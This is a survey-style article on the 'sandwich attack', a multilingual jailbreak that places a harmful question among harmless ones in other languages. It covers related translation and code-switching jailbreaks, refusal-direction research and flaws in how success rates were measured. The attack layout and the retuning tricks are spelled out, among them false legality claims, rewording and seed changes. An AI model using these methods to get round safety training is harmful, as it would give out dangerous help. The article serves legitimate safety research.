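# The Sandwich Attack: A Mixed-Language Jailbreak of Language Models

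## Safety training and earlier jailbreaks in other languages

The sandwich attack is a way to get a language model to answer a harmful question by placing it in the middle of several harmless ones, each in a different language. Bibek Upadhayay and Vahid Behzadan (2024) of the University of New Haven introduced it in *Sandwich Attack*, posted on arXiv in April 2024 and published in June at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. Their work built on about a year of research by others into why models refuse harmful requests and why they refuse less reliably outside English.

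### Safety training, jailbreaks and black-box access

A language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a vast collection taken largely from the web. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Training it to refuse is called safety training, and it usually works by rewarding the answers that human raters, or another model standing in for them, prefer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe the goal as restricting a model to a "safe" subset of its capabilities, which is apt because the model still has the others.

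Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as a modified prompt P′ that an attacker sends in place of a prompt P that the model would refuse. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P, and fails if the model refuses. Replies that miss the point or make no sense are labelled "unclear". The scheme doesn't assess whether an answer is accurate or useful. In languages that a model handles badly, most replies can be "unclear".

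Wei and colleagues assume an attacker with black-box access, who can type prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or training data. Their attacker also cannot change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Upadhayay and Behzadan also call their attack black-box, but they allow themselves their own system prompt.

### What counts as a low-resource language

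A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data. The training data of commercial models is mostly secret, so researchers estimate each language's share from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Many languages are far below 0.1%. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% and Zulu 0.0011%, according to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026).

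Studies differ in how they classify languages by resources. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) sorts them by how much labelled and unlabelled text exists for research. It classes Bengali as mid-resource and Hindi and Arabic as high-resource, whereas Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low and the other two as medium. A large share of the web also doesn't guarantee that a model is capable in a language. *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-4 did better on translated exam questions in Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek than in Mandarin or Japanese. It instead ranks languages by how far their word order departs from that of English. The definition matters for the sandwich attack because some of its prompts use Vietnamese, Japanese and Portuguese, which are all above the 1% line.

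### Two explanations of failure

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Training has taught the model to follow harmless-looking instructions like this, and a refusal is very unlikely to come after words of agreement. On a set of 32 harmful prompts, this attack worked on GPT-4 22% of the time. When the required opening was a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%.

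The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is relevant to languages. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoding. It answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear. This kind of attack therefore needs a model that can understand the encoded request.

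Their examples include translation, ciphers, Pig Latin and "distractor" prompts, which hide a request among unrelated ones. Distractor prompts worked 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. The sandwich attack combines translation with distractors. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge the similarity to distractor prompts but stress that their own prompt explicitly asks for an answer to every question.

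Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of commercial models, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They noted earlier claims that safety training transfers between languages, but advised caution about the extent of this transfer. In October 2023, two groups tested it directly.

### The translation attacks of 2023

Yong and colleagues, at Brown University, used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages. They gave each version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and had human annotators label each one as bypass, reject or unclear. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

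The much-quoted figure of 79% is a combined rate for the four low-resource languages, not the rate for any one of them. It counts an instruction as a success if at least one of the four versions got through, which is a fair model of an attacker who keeps trying. The gap between low- and high-resource languages remains when the other groups are counted the same way. The four mid-resource languages reached 22% and the four high-resource ones 11%, and no single language in either group passed 15%.

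The comparison with other jailbreaks is less reliable. Yong and colleagues compare their translation attack's 79% success rate with 56% for AIM, a popular English role-play prompt, but AIM had one try per instruction and translation had four. Zulu, the most successful single language, did about as well as AIM.

About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Often GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the prompt into English. As with Base64, a model that barely knows a language may fail to refuse in it, but it also fails to give a harmful answer. Yong and colleagues interpreted their results as mismatched generalization, but acknowledged that they had shown how translation gets past the safeguards, not why.

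Deng and colleagues built a question set called MultiJail in work led from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. It holds 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, three from each resource level. Fifteen of the prompts came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 300 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people trying to draw harmful answers from a model. Deng and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 every prompt both on its own, as an ordinary speaker of the language might ask it, and with the English text of AIM attached. GPT-4 then labelled the answers after machine translation into English. In a pilot, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

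| Unsafe answers on MultiJail (%) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, English | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Plain prompt, average of nine other languages | 10.19 | 5.96 |
| Plain prompt, success in at least one language | 44.76 | 27.30 |
| With AIM, English | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| With AIM, average of nine other languages | 80.92 | 40.71 |
| With AIM, success in at least one language | 99.37 | 79.05 |

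Later papers mostly cite 80.92% and 40.71%, which are averages for prompts with AIM attached. AIM accounts for most of the effect, since in English alone it already brought ChatGPT to 72%. In their April preprint, Upadhayay and Behzadan mistakenly give the two numbers as the success rates of an attacker who needs only one of several languages to work. The correct figures for that attacker are 44.76% and 27.30% with plain prompts, or 99.37% and 79.05% with AIM. Marx and Dunaiski make a similar mistake when they compare their own low rates with 83% for Swahili on the older ChatGPT. That figure also comes from prompts with AIM, while plain Swahili prompts drew unsafe answers only 7.94% of the time.

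The plain prompts are therefore the better evidence on language. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose from 4.34% in the high-resource languages to 14.92% in the low-resource ones, and GPT-4's from 3.60% to 10.16%. Individual languages varied widely around these averages. On ChatGPT, Bengali reached 28.25%, but Swahili had the same rate as Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and Thai, a medium-resource one, had a higher rate than either. A language's share of the web is at best a rough guide to how well safety training covers it. Machine-translated prompts led to slightly more unsafe answers than native speakers' versions (11.15% against 10.19%), so an attacker would not need to know the language.

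### From translating a request to mixing languages

The plain prompts in both studies are entire requests translated into one other language. As Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, every part of the request changes language at once, so the results cannot show which part mattered. A mixed-language prompt contains several languages. It may switch between them within a sentence, as in most code-switching, or between sentences or questions.

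Some jailbreak prompts already mixed languages in 2023, sometimes by accident. Deng and colleagues' AIM prompts combined English instructions with a question in another language. When they translated the instructions into that language too, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instructions.

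*Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT with questions in single languages and then in mixed ones. The researchers first asked it 30 crime-related questions in each of 121 languages. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 184 (5.07%) of these 3,630 questions and refused 1,681. The researchers then split each refused question at its verb, kept a randomly chosen part in the other language and put the rest back into English. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 54 (3.21%) of these mixed-language questions.

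The lower percentage does not mean that mixing is the weaker method, because ChatGPT had already refused all of these questions in full translation. The 54 successes are in addition to the earlier 184. Some of them might have succeeded on any second attempt, however. As a rough comparison, Puttaparthi and colleagues also kept the translated questions unchanged and asked for an answer in a different language, which worked for 27 of the same 1,681. The content of the question also mattered a lot, as a single question accounted for 16 of the 54 successes.

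Xu and colleagues switched languages between turns of a conversation. They first asked a harmless question in English, put a Wikipedia passage in place of the model's reply, and then asked a harmful question in another language. Across ChatGPT and five families of open models, this tended to work better than asking the translated harmful question alone. When they swapped the languages, so that the harmful question was in English, the models mostly refused. The language of the harmful question therefore seems to matter more than the switch.

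Their measure of success is generous, though, because they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, including nonsense and misunderstandings. Three of the five open model families also had no safety alignment to bypass.

By 2026 it was standard to distinguish translating a request from mixing languages within it. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual safety, compares translation with code-switching while keeping the content of the request the same, and classes MultiJail as a test of translation only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two under separate headings. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) places the sandwich attack under "Language Mixing" with code-switching, separately from translation.

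The sandwich attack is an unusual member of that group because its harmful question is entirely in one language. On its own, that question would be a plain translation of the kind that Yong and colleagues tested. The mixing comes only from the surrounding questions. A success could come from the translation, the surrounding questions or both together, and separating these effects would require testing the same question with and without the surrounding ones.

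Upadhayay and Behzadan present the attack as a response to models that had begun to resist harmful prompts simply translated into another language. In the April preprint they write that the earlier attacks "have been patched by the model creators and currently fail to work". By June they had softened this to "generally rendered ineffective" in recent models. They give no figures for either claim, and their own pilot fits the softer one better. In it, Bard, then Google's chatbot, refused plainly translated questions about physical harm in all five languages tested but gave some harmful answers about privacy. Later results were closer to the stronger claim. Of the seven models that Marx and Dunaiski tested with single translated prompts, only one gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language.

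## The parts of the prompt and what each contributes

### The layout

The basic sandwich attack is a single message containing an instruction and five numbered questions.

| Part | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer each question in the language in which it is asked | English |
| Question 1 | Harmless question | A |
| Question 2 | Harmless question | B |
| Question 3 | Harmful question | C |
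| Question 4 | Harmless question | D |
| Question 5 | Harmless question | E |

The harmless questions cover general subjects unrelated to the harmful question. Upadhayay and Behzadan adapted this layout to each model, mostly by changing the languages.

The researchers settled on five questions after shorter prompts failed in a preliminary experiment. They put the harmful question in the middle because, when it came last, models often answered the first questions at such length that they ran out of room, and then refused the harmful question when asked to continue. The middle position also drew more harmful answers, although the paper gives no counts for any of these early tests. The one shorter prompt it describes had two harmless questions followed by the harmful one. The final prompt was longer and also had harmless questions after the harmful one, so either change could explain the improvement.

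The instruction sets the language of each answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will answer every question. Llama 2 often began by agreeing to answer in the requested languages, then declined to answer the third question. This is a little surprising, since Wei and colleagues had argued that a model is very unlikely to refuse after expressing agreement.

### The surrounding questions

Upadhayay and Behzadan explain the surrounding questions with an analogy from psychology. When two things a person is looking for appear in quick succession, the person often misses the second, an effect called the attentional blink. They think a language model given two tasks at once, especially in different languages, similarly concentrates on the main task and neglects the other, and they call this "Attention Blink". Presumably the main task here is answering each question in the right language,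 and the neglected one is checking whether any question is harmful.

Their evidence is an informal check, which they call non-rigorous. They gave a model a complex multilingual question and then asked what its main focus had been. The model usually replied that its main task was to answer the questions in the languages asked. This reply does little more than restate the instruction, and a model's account of its own processing is weak evidence in any case. The analogy is also loose, because people miss the second item altogether, whereas in a successful attack the model reads the harmful question well enough to answer it.

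The distractor prompts of Wei and colleagues are better evidence that surrounding questions could matter, since they often worked without any change of language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, tested the sandwich layout more directly, as one of four parts of a longer jailbreak. The others were a fictional setting and role, a request for arguments on both sides of an issue, and a required phrase in the reply. They removed one part at a time and ran each version 25 times on each of 32 harmful questions, in Chinese and in English. Two bilingual researchers labelled every answer.

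| Attack success rate (%) | Chinese, full prompt | Chinese, no sandwich | English, full prompt | English, no sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6 | 86.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 89.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 75.3 |

The sandwich had a moderate effect, as Huang and colleagues say, but hardly the "consistent" one they describe. Removing it clearly weakened the attack on GPT-4o, made almost no difference on DeepSeek-R1 and helped the attack on Gemini in Chinese. Averaged over the eight comparisons, removing the sandwich lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the request for both sides of the argument lowered it by 39.

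Every prompt in this experiment was entirely in Chinese or entirely in English, so it does not test the language mixture. Huang and colleagues chose a single-language format so that they could compare the two languages. They also put only one harmless item on each side of the harmful question. Since the other components stayed in place, they measured how much a sandwich adds to a prompt that already works most of the time on three of the four models. The harmful questions with no jailbreak succeeded at most 15% of the time, but Huang and colleagues did not test them with only the sandwich. The sandwich might add more to a plain question than it does here.

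### Mixing languages

Upadhayay and Behzadan observed that models can switch languages while writing an answer, but their safeguards tend to fail when they do. They inferred that developers had done safety training mainly in English, then in other languages one at a time, and never in mixtures. This is a specific form of mismatched generalization. Their account of the training is a guess from the models' behaviour, because the developers had not published their safety data.

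The sandwich attack keeps each question in one language, whereas most later experiments on the idea mix languages within a sentence. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested both methods in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. They had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into one code-switched question, which typically contained about eight languages. They also rebuilt the sandwich attack, with two harmless questions in low-resource languages on each side of the harmful one. GPT-4o was also the judge model. They tested ten models and compared the methods in detail on six.

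| Attack success rate (%) | English | Javanese | Rebuilt sandwich | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 46.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

Yoo and colleagues report that code-switching led to 46.7% more successful attacks than English did. This figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where the increase was at least 90% on every model. It matches the raw success rate on Qwen 1.5 and may have come from there.

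The sandwich attack is more usefully compared with plain questions in Javanese, a low-resource language. On average across the six models, plain English questions succeeded 14% of the time, plain Javanese ones 26% and the rebuilt sandwich 28%. The small difference between the last two suggests that the surrounding questions add little. But Yoo and colleagues give the languages of only the harmless questions in the rebuilt sandwich, so its harmful question may not have been in Javanese.

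Their success rates also look too high. GPT-4o's English replies contained a refusal 99% of the time, yet the judge counted nearly 14% of them as successful attacks, so at least one reply in eight counted as both. A reply can refuse and then give harmful details anyway, but Deng and colleagues had found almost none of GPT-4's answers to the same English prompts unsafe. The differences between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

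In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) translated each word of 120 malicious questions into a language chosen at random from a small set. They kept a mixed question only if its meaning survived translation back into English, and they told the model to reply in the same mixture. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers between 0% and 5.83% of the time when the questions were in a single language. With mixed languages, the rate averaged more than 22% and reached 40.34%.

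Low-resource languages cannot explain all of this increase. Mixtures of only high-resource languages still reached 24% on GPT-4o, while the three high-resource languages that Song and colleagues tested individually stayed below 4%. This is the best evidence that mixing languages has its own effect. Mixing the question and requiring a mixed reply both contributed to that effect when tested separately. The sandwich attack also requires replies in several languages, so that instruction may contribute more than it seems to. The measure of harm is a weakness, since Song and colleagues scored the answers with Perspective API, which was built to detect toxic comments and can miss harmful instructions in polite language.

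The researchers also looked for signs of confusion by measuring a model's uncertainty, meaning how evenly it spread probability over the possible first words of a reply. Uncertainty was higher for mixed-language prompts whether the model refused or complied. The results are consistent with mixed languages confusing models, but they don't show that confusion causes the harmful answers.

The two studies differ on whether more languages make a stronger attack. Yoo and colleagues found that success rose steadily up to ten languages. Song and colleagues, who tried two to six, found no further gain beyond about four and saw GPT-3.5 start translating the question instead of answering it.

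By October 2026 the effects looked smaller, at least for mixtures of major languages. Zhou and colleagues split each of 190 harmful requests into an instruction ("write a script") and the harmful content. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish, left the other in English, and compared how often models refused the two versions.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the refusal rate was 5.3 percentage points lower when the harmful content was the translated part, in both Spanish and Chinese. DeepSeek showed the same difference in Spanish but none in Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the time in every version, and its differences were under 2 points. The largest difference, 13.7 points, was for Spanish on Mistral Small 4, and it was the only one that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The harmful content was usually the longer part, so translating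 it put more foreign-language text into the prompt. Still, the clear differences were consistent with Xu and colleagues' 2023 finding that the language of the harmful part matters most.

### The language of the harmful question

Upadhayay and Behzadan chose the language of the harmful question partly by asking models which languages were difficult for them. This method is unreliable. One model's list included "Xjpsa", which does not appear to be a language. In their pilot, Bard answered four of five privacy questions in Vietnamese and three of five in Kannada and Gujarati, but a difference of one question is very weak evidence that the choice of language matters.

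The Sandwich Attack paper describes the attack's languages as low-resource, but by common thresholds Vietnamese and Japanese are not, and neither is Korean, which *Minionese* lists as "mid-high". The label makes more sense for Llama 2, because almost every language except English was scarce in its pretraining data. According to the breakdown its developers published, German was the second-largest language at only 0.17%, and Vietnamese and Korean were both below 0.1%.

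Models can also be poorly protected in a language that is well represented on the web. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three open models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Qwen 2.5 7B had similar rates in Japanese and Korean, while Gemma 2 9B stayed below 8%. In Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in the set, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of the prompts.

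Wang and colleagues then looked inside the models for an explanation. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging the activations for many harmful prompts, and subtracting the average for many harmless ones, gives what researchers call a refusal direction:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful prompts) − mean activation (harmless prompts)

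Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Wang and colleagues found that a direction calculated from English prompts also worked in the other languages, as did directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts. This suggests that a model uses one refusal mechanism across languages, and it counts somewhat against the idea that safety training builds refusal separately in each language.

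Models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters in other languages, so the signal to refuse is weaker. On Llama 3.1, a standard measure of cluster separation was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages they measured. However, separation did not closely match how often the model failed to refuse. Yoruba scored higher than German, even though the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

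Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Across 23 languages, three open models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. They scored each prompt's harmfulness by how far its activation lies along a direction calculated from high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in these languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

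The two findings are compatible, because clusters can overlap in most respects and still differ along one direction. Aziz and colleagues propose that a model often represents a request as harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. They supported this by adding the direction back, which restored many refusals, although low-resource languages needed a larger amount. The model still did not refuse some prompts, so a low score does not fully explain the failures.

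The shared mechanism also seems to fail in some languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English, and adding the English refusal direction cut compliance there to 1%. Adding the same direction in Bashkir and Tajik left compliance above 40%. Directions calculated from those two languages had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. All three languages are low-resource, so protection again varies widely within that category.

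These studies make it plausible that the harmful question's language accounts for much of a sandwich attack's effect, but they all used one question at a time. Aziz and colleagues also calculated their score at the end of the prompt, where a sandwich attack places a harmless question. Harmless text there might lower the score further, but these experiments did not test this.

### The absence of English, and length

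Upadhayay and Behzadan report, based on a few examples, that models refused more often when the prompt contained English. GPT-4 gave a vaguer answer to a harmful question when the prompt included English, though they judged that answer harmful too. Claude 3 Opus refused when its system prompt was in English and answered when it was not. They note that Bard was an exception and answered harmful questions even with English in the prompt. They suggest that English text activates "safety alignment neurons", but they did not examine any model's internals.

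Later results are mixed on whether including English makes refusal more likely. Song and colleagues found that one series of high-resource mixtures that included English succeeded less often on GPT-4o than a series without it. But the two series also differed in their other languages, and including English made almost no difference in mixtures of closely related Germanic languages. The code-switched questions of Yoo and colleagues are stronger evidence against a general rule. English made up 21% of the text, more than any other language, and the models usually replied entirely in English, yet these questions worked better than any other method on five of the six models. Deng and colleagues had also found that a role-play jailbreak worked better with its instructions in English than in translation. If English does make refusal more likely, other features of a prompt can outweigh that effect.

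The observation about length is just as tentative. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspect that safeguards struggle to assess long content, because the five-question prompt succeeded where the three-question one had failed. Gemini Pro resisted five questions but gave some harmful answers to a nine-question "Double Sandwich". They think the model's larger token limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle, may have helped its safeguards cope with longer answers. But a few short questions use very little of a limit of about 30,000 tokens. The nine-question version also used a different set of languages, so length was not the only change. To isolate the effect of length, they would have needed to add harmless questions while keeping the languages the same.

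## The 2024 experiment on six models

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested the sandwich attack on Bard, Llama-2-70B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Their paper refers to "five different models" but lists these six. Claude 3 Opus was probably added late, since the sentence on overall success in the April preprint names only the other five. All six models have since been superseded, so these results from early 2024 do not describe the models people use today.

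### Questions, translation and labels

The harmful questions came from the Forbidden Question Set, which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built for *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts that people share online. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions about each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, then checked the questions by hand. Upadhayay and Behzadan used 50 of these 390 questions: ten about illegal activity, and five each about privacy violations, pornography, malware, physical harm, hate speech, government decisions, fraud and economic harm. They don't explain how they chose the questions within each category.

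Google's translation service translated the questions into the other languages. Machine translation could have affected the results, but it isn't clear in which direction. Marx and Dunaiski found that jailbreaks succeeded more often in languages with better automatic translation, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the measure of quality. But that comparison covers only a few languages, and Deng and colleagues found that unsafe answers were slightly more common with machine translation than with native speakers' translations.

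GPT-4 was the judge model and labelled the replies in two rounds. In the first, it translated each reply into English and classified it as safe, neutral or unsafe. In the second, Google's service translated the replies, GPT-4 labelled the English text, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. They added the second round because GPT-4 had trouble recognising harm in mixed-language replies, and they call its results "near-ground truth".

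The paper doesn't define the three labels or report how many labels the review changed. The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus label its own replies, and its labels differed from GPT-4's on six of them. A human annotator agreed with Claude's label on four of the six, which is the only clue to how often GPT-4 was wrong.

### Results

| Model (50 questions each) | Unsafe, reviewed | Neutral, reviewed | Safe, reviewed | 95% interval for the unsafe rate | Unsafe, GPT-4's own translation |
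|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 41 | 2 | 7 | 69–90% | 43 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 33 | 1 | 16 | 52–78% | 23 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31 | 5 | 14 | 48–74% | 30 |
| Gemini Pro | 29 | 5 | 16 | 44–71% | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 2 | 29 | 26–52% | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 3 | 33 | 17–42% | 14 |
| Total | 167 | 18 | 115 | | 142 |

Upadhayay and Behzadan report an overall success rate "exceeding 50%" and safe responses 38% of the time. Both figures match the reviewed labels, where 167 of 300 answers (55.7%) were unsafe and 115 (38.3%) were safe. With GPT-4's own translations, 142 answers (47.3%) were unsafe, which is below the reported success rate.

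The totals also resolve an inconsistency in the paper, where the captions and main text disagree about which of two bar charts shows which round. Only one chart adds up to the headline figures, and it also has the higher counts for GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 that the text attributes to the reviewed round.

The paper describes the differences between the rounds as slight, which is true for four of the models. But Gemini Pro's count rose from 16 to 29 and Llama 2's from 23 to 33. Gemini Pro looked exactly as safe as GPT-4 in the first round and much less safe in the second. The translator changed and human review was added at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the differences.

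Fifty questions per model is also a small sample. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing which underlying rates are reasonably consistent with a count. Claude 3 Opus gave 14 unsafe answers, which is consistent with a rate from about 17% to 42%, and GPT-4 gave 19, which is consistent with 26% to 52%. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two models is uncertain. Bard's range of 69% to 90% is well above both, but it overlaps with those of the other three models. The intervals account only for the limited number of questions, not for labelling mistakes or differences in how the researchers treated each model.

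### The missing baseline

The success rates don't measure how much the sandwich adds, because Upadhayay and Behzadan did not also ask the models the same 50 questions on their own, either in English or in the language of the harmful question. They write that the models decline harmful questions asked in a single language, whether English or another, but they give counts only from a small pilot on Bard. In that pilot, Bard answered four of five plain Vietnamese questions, close to its 82% rate in the full experiment, where the harmful question was also in Vietnamese. The pilot is too small to prove much, but it suggests that Bard's rate might have been high without the surrounding questions.

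Shen and colleagues provide a rough baseline in English. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full question set with no jailbreak, and the models' resistance depended heavily on the subject of the question.

| Questions answered when asked plainly in English (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Illegal activity | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Malware | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Physical harm | 11.3 | 12.0 |
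| Hate speech | 13.3 | 24.0 |
| Privacy violations | 13.3 | 22.0 |
| Government decisions | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| Economic harm | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Pornography | 76.7 | 79.3 |

Fifteen of the 50 questions in the sandwich experiment came from the last three categories. Weighting the rates by the number of questions in each category gives an expected unsafe-answer rate of 22% for GPT-3.5 (about 11 of 50) and 27% for GPT-4 (about 14 of 50). With the sandwich attack, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 31 unsafe answers, so something in the attack very probably worked. GPT-4 gave 19, and the 27% estimate is just inside the interval for that result, so on this comparison the attack may have added little.

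The comparison is loose, however. Shen and colleagues counted any reply that answered the question, but Upadhayay and Behzadan might have labeled some of those replies "safe". In that case, the true baseline would be lower and the attack's effect larger. The models may also have been more or less likely to answer the 50 chosen questions than the others in the same categories. Shen and colleagues tested versions of the models from March 2023, though this may matter less, at least for GPT-3.5. Across all 13 categories, it answered plain questions at a rate between 41.0% and 41.6% in three versions released that year.

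Later work shows that a proper baseline is practical. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, reports results for code-switched prompts as differences from the results of asking directly. An equivalent test of the sandwich attack would ask the same 50 questions in English, on their own in the other language, and in that language with the surrounding questions.

### Retuning and the "universal" claim

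No single prompt worked on all six models, although Upadhayay and Behzadan call the attack "universal". The versions they had used on Bard and Llama 2 failed on the GPT models, the simple version failed on Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini Pro needed the nine-question version. Only the general idea carried over from model to model, so the word "adaptive" in the paper's title describes the attack better.

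Some of the changes went beyond the sandwich itself. When Bard refused certain categories of question, the researchers added a false claim that the request was legal. This is itself a jailbreak technique, and the paper doesn't report how many of Bard's 41 unsafe answers depended on it. The researchers also reworded the harmful questions after noticing that models refused one common phrasing more often.

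Gemini Pro ran with less protection than usual. The paper states that "model safety training was kept to a minimum" in the requests to avoid blocked answers. A user can't alter a model's training through a request, so this presumably refers to the adjustable safety settings that Google offered developers. Gemini Pro's 29 unsafe answers are a poor guide to its behavior under stricter settings.

Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes replaced the harmful question with a harmless one and answered that, and Gemini Pro sometimes just copied out the questions. The researchers got harmful answers to the same questions by adjusting the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

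Repeated attempts can raise a success rate a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A question that works on 20% of attempts would work at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. Upadhayay and Behzadan don't report how many times they tried each question, or whether the number differed between models.

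Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be unfair however large the sample. The sandwich experiment has a similar problem, because the prompts and safety settings differed between models, and the number of attempts may have too. Its results can't reliably rank the six models by safety, even where the intervals are far apart.

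Adjusting the prompts is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can be jailbroken, since a real attacker would do the same. The experiment shows that each of the six models gave some harmful answers to some version of the attack. The exact rates are less trustworthy because the researchers seem to have adjusted their prompts on the same questions they used to calculate the rates. Testing the finished prompts on new questions would have shown whether the rates held up.

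### Whether an unsafe answer is a useful one

An answer can contain harmful content without helping an attacker. Upadhayay and Behzadan asked GPT-4 to score replies for accuracy. After translating them, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies an average of 90 out of 100 and Gemini Pro's 86. But these scores seem to cover the whole reply, including the answers to the harmless questions, so they are a poor measure of how accurate the harmful part is.

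*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to doubt that unsafe answers in other languages are always useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a successful example from Yong and colleagues' translation attack, in which GPT-4 had appeared to comply with a request in Scots Gaelic. The published answer was cut off after its opening. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request and printed three complete replies. All three began much like the original, but none gave any useful information. Souly and colleagues describe the outputs as "generally vacuous or incoherent". This is a single request, so it doesn't show how many of the other successes were empty.

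They then built StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores answers on quality as well as compliance. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

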